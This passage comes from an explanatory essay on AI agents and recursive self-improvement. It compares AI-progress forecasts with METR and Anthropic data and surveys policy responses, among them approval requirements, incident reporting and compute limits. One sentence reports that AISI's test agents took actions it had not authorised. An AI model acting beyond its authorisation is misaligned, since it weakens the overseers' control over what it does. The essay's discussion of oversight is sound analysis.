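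They also doubt that current tests show how close RSI is, because most of these tests use tasks with easily checked answers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between agents' performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. In their first tests, they asked agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

Much of the evidence on agents in use fits this account. On GitHub, coding activity rose far more than software releases did, and METR's researchers found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. But the gap between checkable and open-ended work is not fixed. On the Remote Labor Index, which human judges score, the best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. According to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May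 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Coding tasks are weaker evidence about research judgment, but agents have clearly improved on vague instructions too.

Slow adoption also gives less protection in AI research and cybercrime, the two areas that most worry people who see agents as an urgent priority. AI companies adopt their own tools quickly. The median OpenAI researcher used agents modestly at the start of the year but was using more than $600 of computing a day by mid-August. Criminals don't have to wait for a regulator or a professional body, though they still have to find targets and turn stolen access into money. A hospital may therefore take years to adopt agents for its own work but face attacks by them much sooner.

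One reason to take the paper's policy proposals seriously is that they don't recommend doing nothing. They call for a broad set of defences, of which alignment (making models follow human intentions and values) is only one. The paper argues that resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence and should become central. It also predicts that highly capable models will stay widely available, so its proposals avoid relying on keeping them out of the wrong hands.

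They also want serious reform of the institutions that organise knowledge, work and government, and better measurement of AI's benefits, harms and effects on jobs. They plan to repeat their open-ended research tests as models improve, to get early warning if they are wrong about RSI. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice, which they see as protecting the status quo at the expense of progress.

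### How the forecasts have done

Forecasters have erred in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score that August was 74.9%. Agents had solved about half of the tasks early in the year, so they made roughly 70% of the predicted gain. Only about 84% of the tasks are sound, slightly less than the target, so flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the miss.

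By November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that AI research was speeding up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. His judgment depends on METR's central estimate that the pace had doubled, and would probably not hold if the true multiplier were 1.4. A scenario can also predict progress that is too fast on one measure and too slow on another, so a comparison on a single measure can't show whether the whole forecast is accurate.

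Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year was too low. Cotra had given a one-in-five chance of a horizon above about 40 hours, but within weeks, after METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, raised the year-end estimate to more than 100 hours. METR's November tests suggest that the horizon was about 40 hours in September. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 80 hours by the end of December, so the revised estimate may prove somewhat too high. Both comparisons are rough because the task suite has changed since the forecasts.

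Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research, with no people needed, by the end of 2026. METR's findings at Anthropic now make that very unlikely. That doesn't make the forecast bad, since events given a 10% chance should usually not happen.

More cautious forecasters have also struggled. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. This is well below METR's central estimate, though within the range of 1.1 to 2.9 that METR got from different analyses. Optimists made a larger mistake about everyday work in METR's 2025 trial, where experts predicted that AI would cut the time developers took by more than a third, but it increased that time by 19%.

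These cases suggest that forecasters have recently underestimated progress on tasks with clear answers, and were earlier too optimistic about ordinary work. That fits the distinction Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan draw, but a few well-known forecasts are a small and selective sample. The three researchers' own view is also harder to test, because a claim that adoption takes decades in safety-critical fields can't be proved wrong within a year or two.

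Extrapolating the trend in automation is even less reliable. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extends Anthropic's data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with the research plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. The projected date depends on the type of curve used. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If the February figure is taken as 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve reaches it around February 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the remaining work is harder to automate.

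### What governments have done, and what both sides could support

Governments have started to treat agents as a distinct problem, mostly through testing and voluntary guidance. AISI tests models before release, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra, and publishes incident reports when its own test agents do something it did not authorise. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI built a network with a reviewed security design, which is closer to a careful company's network than its earlier test ranges were.

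In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for public comments on the security of AI agents, and the next month it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Part of its work covers identity and authorisation, so that a computer system can identify which agent is acting, on whose behalf and with what permissions. Singapore's voluntary framework for agents, also published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach and to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval.

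Limits of this kind make sense whether progress is fast or slow. They cause some delay because people have to approve certain steps, and approval does little good if people give it without looking. Companies can require approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

Compulsory incident reports would also help both sides. People who fear a loss of control would learn about early signs of it, and people who expect ordinary accidents would learn which ones are common. To be useful, the reports should include the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble, which the companies' October disclosures left out.

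The two sides agree to some extent on tracking AI's role in AI research. OpenAI says that it and other companies should be legally required to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), and Kapoor and his co-authors want that progress measured better. METR's work at Anthropic shows why voluntary access may not be enough, since the company decided what the public could read. A regulator could see confidential evidence without publishing it, which would address Anthropic's concern about helping competitors. Tests should include open-ended research as well as tasks with clear answers, because the two sides make different predictions about open-ended research.

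Better cyber defence is the easiest measure to justify. Organisations already face human attackers, so repairing old systems, keeping backups and practising recovery would be worthwhile even if agents stopped improving. Faster progress makes this work more urgent. The work also fits Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's emphasis on resilience.

The two sides disagree most about slowing AI development. Mowshowitz wants companies to stop, or governments to stop them, while Kapoor and his co-authors accept that slowing down can buy time but don't want safety to depend on it. OpenAI's experience suggests that a partial pause may slow research overall less than it appears to. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and in the following week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. Use on other models rose by 17%, offsetting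 about 85% of that fall, which implies that total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. The restrictions may still have made work on the riskiest model safer, but a government that wanted to slow research overall would have to limit total computing power and check that companies complied.
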